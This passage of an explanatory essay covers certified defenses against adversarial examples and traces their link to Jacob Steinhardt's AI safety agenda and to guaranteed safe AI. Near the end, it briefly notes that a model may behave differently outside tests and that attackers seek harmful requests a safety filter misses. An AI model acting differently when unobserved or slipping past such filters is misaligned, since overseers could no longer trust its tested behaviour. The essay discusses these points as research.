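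For a single ReLU, the linear program is tighter than the semidefinite program. The semidefinite program's advantage comes from treating units jointly, and it grows with the network. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that for a network with n inputs, n hidden units and random weights of ±1, with very high probability, the linear bound grows at least as fast as n², while the semidefinite bound grows no faster than n^1.5.

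The method works less well on deeper networks. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) studied a related problem in which the attacker must bring the network's output close to a chosen target. For that problem, the relaxation is generally exact for networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions, but usually loose for networks with several.

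### Scaling up

Standard solvers for semidefinite programs would need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 units, because they store a very large matrix. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), by Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues including Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, presents a solver that avoids storing this matrix. It improves a dual solution step by step, using only forward and backward passes through the network.

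On an adversarially trained convolutional network for MNIST, the new solver certified 87.8% of test images at ε = 0.1, compared with 0.4% for a linear program. On CIFAR-10, at ε = 2/255, it certified 39.6%, compared with 5.8%. The certified error of the four-layer network in the table fell from 18% to 9%, though on a different sample of images, largely because the new solver started from tighter limits on the intermediate units. But certifying a convolutional network could take up to three hours per image, and the bounds were looser for larger networks. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, 64% of images survived PGD, but the solver certified only 32.8%.

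Linear relaxations are much faster to solve than semidefinite programs. To test whether a better solver could make them tight enough, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, spent more than 22 CPU-years solving the best relaxation of this kind exactly. The exact solutions did not significantly narrow the gap to PGD, so the looseness came from the relaxation rather than the solver. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) showed that a tighter relaxation of individual units can get past this barrier without the joint treatment of units that makes semidefinite programs slow to solve.

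Like Reluplex, a branch-and-bound verifier splits the problem into cases, with a unit on or off, only when it has to. It computes a quick bound for each case and splits further only if the bound doesn't settle that case.

In practice, a verifier works well only if the network was trained to be verifiable. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran such a verifier for up to 10 minutes per image on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. At ε = 2/255, the network classified 73% of test images correctly under a strong set of attacks, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the images it tried. De Palma then used this network as a teacher for a second one, whose training loss combined an attack with a simple upper bound. The second network did slightly worse under attack, at 71%, but its certified accuracy was about 64%. The 2018 idea of training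 against a certificate is therefore still in use, although the most successful methods now combine the upper bound with a lower bound. Surprisingly, the loosest relaxation, which only tracks an interval for each unit, works best in training because it is easier to optimize. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also uses a teacher to train a certifiable network.

Semidefinite programs alone remain impractical beyond about 10,000 units, but they can help derive better fast bounds. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for attackers who can move an image only a limited Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The images within that distance form a ball, and fast verifiers bound this ball poorly because they enclose it in a box. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so the corners of the box are √3,072, or about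 55, times farther from the image than the attacker can go. *SDP-CROWN* uses a semidefinite relaxation to derive a linear bound that fits the ball, with only one extra parameter per layer. On a network with 65,000 units, it certified 63.5% of images at 73 seconds each, while three leading verifiers certified between 2.5% and 6%.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

For attacks with a limit on total distance, designers can also build the guarantee into the network. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network, and the margin directly gives a certified radius. This resembles Grad-cert, except that the architecture limits the slope. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues knew of no expressive type of network with built-in robustness. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) have since scaled such networks to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*.

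Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Moving the original image slightly barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so a clear winner stays the winner. If a share p of the copies, more than half, receives the winning label, that label is safe within a distance of

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

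where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. Since p has to be estimated from a finite number of copies, the guarantee is probabilistic, with a small chance that a certificate is wrong. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier. More noise extends the reach of the certificates: in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), doubling σ raised certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 5.4% to 24.8% at a radius of 2.

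The table gives results from De Palma for branch and bound, from *LipNeXt* for built-in guarantees, and from the hybrid-convolution paper for smoothing.

| Images | Attack model | Certified accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | each value changes by at most 2/255 | 64.4% | branch and bound |
| CIFAR-10 | each value changes by at most 8/255 | 35.05% | branch and bound |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | each value changes by at most 1/255 | 14.1% | branch and bound |
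| CIFAR-10 | total distance at most 36/255 | 81.7% | built-in |
| ImageNet | total distance at most 36/255 | 41.2% | built-in |
| ImageNet | total distance at most 1 | 22.4% | built-in |
| CIFAR-10 | total distance at most 0.75 | 44.3% | smoothing |
| ImageNet | total distance at most 1.5 | 32.7% | smoothing |

The attack models differ too much for there to be a single record. An attacker who changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves it a total distance of 0.43, about three times the 36/255 in the fourth row. De Palma's figures were the best for ReLU networks in February 2026, but at 8/255 other architectures with built-in limits do better. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) found that methods using diffusion models, a type of image generator, still had the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet, though its own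 method ran 9 to 12 times faster.

Certification also still reduces accuracy on unaltered images. De Palma's network for 8/255 classifies 55% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 78% for its adversarially trained teacher.

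## How the work relates to Steinhardt's safety agenda

Steinhardt was writing about long-term risks from AI two years before the first certified-defense paper appeared, and organizations concerned with those risks helped fund the research. The papers mostly discuss computer security, and their proofs cover attacks that change pixels or add training points within set limits. Whether such proofs could help control much more capable systems depends largely on the problem of stating what a proof should guarantee, which Steinhardt raised in 2015.

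### The 2015 essay

As a graduate student, Steinhardt argued in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015) that AI needs as much safety engineering as a bridge, and asked whether it needs more. He thought that machine learning did not yet meet even ordinary engineering standards, because trained models were hard to understand, were hard to divide into parts, and could fail when the data changed. He cited a program for recognizing names in text that was 92% accurate on one dataset but 58% accurate on another that looked similar.

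He tentatively answered yes to the second question. Engineers can describe the safety of a bridge with a few properties, such as tensile strength, but an AI system may have to act in a far more open-ended world. He also thought that AI would acquire knowledge more easily than values. A system can notice that its beliefs are false when its predictions turn out wrong, but it may never get evidence that it has learned the wrong values.

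Steinhardt proposed five areas of research: formal specification and verification, learning human values, learning from indirect evidence, making AI decisions transparent, and assessing risks and policies. A specification formally states what a proof must guarantee, and verification is proving it. He considered specification a major open challenge even for simple tasks. For example, a program might transcribe speech almost perfectly, yet nobody knew what formal language could express "transcribes speech correctly".

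The essay's connection to the later papers is general. Steinhardt wanted systems that work under well-understood assumptions, and the assumptions behind a certificate have to be stated exactly. The essay doesn't mention adversarial examples or poisoned data, so it was not a plan for those papers.

He went into more detail that August in a conversation with Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk for which he was then a science advisor. According to the notes, *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015), computer scientists could verify only narrow, low-level requirements, such as that a number stays within a range or that a program cannot read forbidden data. They lacked the mathematical tools to state complicated requirements about the real world, and Steinhardt thought too few people were working on this.

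Even the simple guarantees could fail because of side channels, which are routes of attack that the proof doesn't cover. For example, a program might never output a secret key but take slightly longer to run with some keys than with others. An attacker who timed the program precisely could then work out the key, even though the proof that the program never outputs it is correct.

The 2018 image certificate is close to the kind of requirement that Steinhardt had described as verifiable. It proves that one number, the margin, stays above zero as long as the pixels stay within a range. It does not make progress on the harder problem of stating complex requirements.

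### *Concrete Problems* and the grants

In 2016 Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with researchers at Google, OpenAI and other institutions. One of these co-authors, Olah, complained in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative, and wanted to ground it in real machine learning research. *Concrete Problems* covers five problems: harmful side effects, systems that game their measure of success, supervision with limited human feedback, safe exploration, and inputs unlike the training data. The last is closest to certified defenses, but ordinary changes in data involve no attacker and have no known limit such as ε.

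*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* and the NeurIPS 2018 follow-up on images both acknowledge funding from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute works on large-scale risks from technology. It gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers in the first round of its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

Liang's share was $255,160. He proposed learning algorithms with strong guarantees in the Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*. He planned, in part, to use minimax optimization to find models that work under every set of conditions in a "safe" family, instead of fitting one expected set. The poisoning paper has a similar structure, with a family of attacks in place of a family of conditions. Liang also wanted systems to detect when their assumptions had failed and switch to a reasonable fallback, which the certificates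 don't do.

Kumar's 2016 article on the project, *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, lists a 2016 paper by Steinhardt and Liang on estimating a model's risk without supervision. It also describes a June 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning, where participants discussed how to make classifiers withstand attacks on both training and test data. The Stanford group took up both threats over the next two years. Liang told Kumar that average accuracy was a poor measure for AI safety, and asked what anyone should do with a system that is 80% reliable.

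Open Philanthropy recommended a larger grant of $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and about three graduate students, according to its *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017). The proposed topics included robustness against adversarial attacks, verification of machine learning software, and models that know when they are uncertain. This is probably the funding that the poisoning paper acknowledges, but the paper doesn't specify a grant, and the grant description doesn't mention Steinhardt or either paper.

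Liang thought general principles from this work were reasonably likely to help with global catastrophic risks, though that benefit would be much harder to measure than technical progress. Open Philanthropy disagreed with him about which problems were most promising and deliberately left the agenda open. It also wanted to train young researchers and establish AI safety as a field. The grant is therefore good evidence that Open Philanthropy saw robustness as part of AI safety, but weak evidence that it expected bounds on pixel changes in particular to make advanced AI safe.

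### What a pixel bound leaves out

The image certificate's specification requires the network to give the correct label for every image whose pixels all lie within ε of the original's. Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledged that this ε limit is only a proxy for changes a person would not notice, which are hard to define. They used it because nobody knew how to build a high-performing classifier that was robust even in this limited sense.

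Raising ε does not solve the problem of covering more realistic attacks. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray, so no classifier can meet the specification for all of them. That bound is too strict, yet it still excludes changes that keep an image's meaning clear to a person.

A sticker on a road sign is one such change, because it alters a few pixels by a large amount each. Suppose a linear classifier with 784 pixels has an average absolute weight of 0.05 and gives an image a margin of 4. Changing every pixel by 0.1 lowers the margin by at most 3.92, so the certificate holds. But if 40 of the pixels have an absolute weight of 0.2, a sticker over them could change each by as much as 1 and lower the margin by 8, which would fool the classifier even though the certificate is correct.

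A specification for stickers could let the pixels inside a known square take any value and keep the rest fixed. If the position is unknown, the defender has to certify every possible square. A sticker 5 pixels wide has 576 possible positions on an image of a handwritten digit, so certifying them all would take ten days per image at the 25 minutes that each SDP-cert computation took in 2018. Even then, the proof would only cover a digital patch on a fixed image, while a camera sees a real sign from changing angles and in changing light.

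Rewording a sentence doesn't involve pixels, so the defender needs a different kind of limit. One option is a list of permitted substitutions. If an attacker may keep each word of a ten-word sentence or replace it with one of five synonyms, there are about 60 million versions. This set is precisely defined, and a relaxation might cover all of it without checking the versions one by one. But the list is only a rough guide to meaning. In a film review, replacing "sick" with "ill" could turn slang praise into nonsense, and a person could also reorder the sentence, which the list doesn't allow for.

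Harmful requests are even harder to specify. A developer might want a language model to refuse to help anyone make a nerve agent, however they ask. The specification would have to cover requests in other languages, requests disguised as fiction, and a series of questions that each look harmless. It would also have to define "help", because an ordinary chemistry lesson may contain part of the answer. The developer could train a second model to recognize such requests and prove something about the ones it flags, but an attacker would then look for requests it misses.

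Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang discussed this limitation in their 2018 follow-up. They noted that visible alterations to images and rewordings of text had no well-defined mathematical models, but hoped that the mathematics of bounded changes would be a useful building block. That hope seems partly justified. Their semidefinite program accepts any linear or quadratic constraints on the input, so it could handle the sticker at a known position. It helps much less with the nerve agent, because there is no precise set of requests to relax.

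They also described guarantees against bounded changes as sufficient, though not necessary, for robustness in the real world. Calling them sufficient seems too strong, because the linear classifier above has such a guarantee and is still vulnerable to a sticker.

### From certificates to empirical work

Steinhardt later became a professor at Berkeley. In an undated statement published by the Future of Life Institute (*Jacob Noah Steinhardt*), he names *Concrete Problems*, *AI Alignment Research Overview* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* among his position papers on AI safety. When he wrote it, he was working on topics including robustness, reward hacking, forecasting and interpretability (the study of how models work internally).

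The 2019 overview divides technical work into four categories: the alignment problem itself, detecting failures in advance, learning from experience which methods work, and combining many components safely in a large engineering project. The alignment problem includes giving systems good goals and making them behave well on unfamiliar inputs. The overview gives adversarial images as an example of a problem concrete enough to direct research and persuade more people to care about it.

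Steinhardt thought that machine learning researchers undervalued abstract arguments, such as asking what would happen if a system maximized its reward. But he was uncomfortable relying on them alone. Rigorous testing could show whether a proposed solution works and reveal problems nobody had thought of. He recommended red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail, and examining models' inner workings.

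This was not an argument against certificates, which are computed for an actual network and so do not depend on a thought experiment about a future one. Their weakness is that they limit only the failures someone has already specified. Steinhardt also warned that the overview did not describe his own research interests, so it is poor evidence that he changed direction.

Robustness remained part of Steinhardt's safety agenda. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which he co-authored, lists it first among four problems and defines it as withstanding hazards. The other three are identifying hazards, steering systems, and reducing the dangers of deployment. Nicholas Carlini, another co-author, had broken many proposed defenses, and those failures made certificates attractive.

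By 2023 Steinhardt was concentrating on large models. In his talk *Aligning Massive Models* (2023), he tried to connect failures in current systems with those that people fear in future ones. The talk was about intent alignment, which means getting a system to conform to its designer's intended goals. These goals are often the kind of complex requirement that he had said in 2015 nobody could state formally. In 2024 he co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for studying the behavior and inner workings of AI models.

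Steinhardt's emphasis moved from proofs toward observation. The specification problem and the rise of language models far too large for existing certificates may have contributed, though both explanations are guesses. Testing also has a weakness, because a model may behave differently outside a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

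### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers want to extend proofs to far more capable systems. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or limits the probability that it doesn't. The image certificate is a very small example, in which the world model is the set of permitted images, the specification is the correct label, and the verifier is the semidefinite program.

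The case for the proposal starts from the limits of testing, since a sufficiently powerful system might do irreversible damage the first time it fails in a way that no test caught. Critics can accept this and still doubt that a proof would help, because a proof based on an inaccurate model of the world may guarantee little about the real world, as with the program that leaks its key through timing.

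If the proposal were applied to an insulin pump, the specification might be that the patient's blood sugar stays between two limits, and the world model would describe how the body responds to insulin and food. Since patients differ, the model needs a range of possible responses. If the range is too narrow, a real patient may fall outside it. If it is too wide, no dose is provably safe and the verifier rejects every plan, just as loose relaxations make certificates useless.

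Proponents can reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models when they approve bridges and aircraft, and that writing a model down lets others inspect and correct it. They can also start with narrow systems, where the requirements are fairly clear. This argument is good for insulin pumps but weaker for a general assistant or an AI that does scientific research because, as Steinhardt pointed out in 2015, the existing tools for specifying safety work well only in narrow domains.

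A more ambitious reply is that the specification needn't capture all human values if it can exclude the worst catastrophes. This would make it much shorter, but not necessarily easy to write. For example, "Never help anyone make a nerve agent" is a short rule about a catastrophe, but it has all the difficulties described above.

Proving that a network has a property may be easier than stating the property precisely. Raghunathan and colleagues discussed Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide most questions about what programs do. But programmers can write particular programs that they know how to verify, and the 2018 results suggested that developers could likewise train networks to be verifiable. Current certificates still cover only modest networks, and obtaining them usually reduces accuracy. Better tools may reduce the computation needed for verification, but developers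 would still need to state precisely what to prove.

Raghunathan and colleagues expected certificates to be necessary for machine learning in critical infrastructure, such as internet traffic routing. Network engineers can already measure delays and lost data, so they have something definite to specify.
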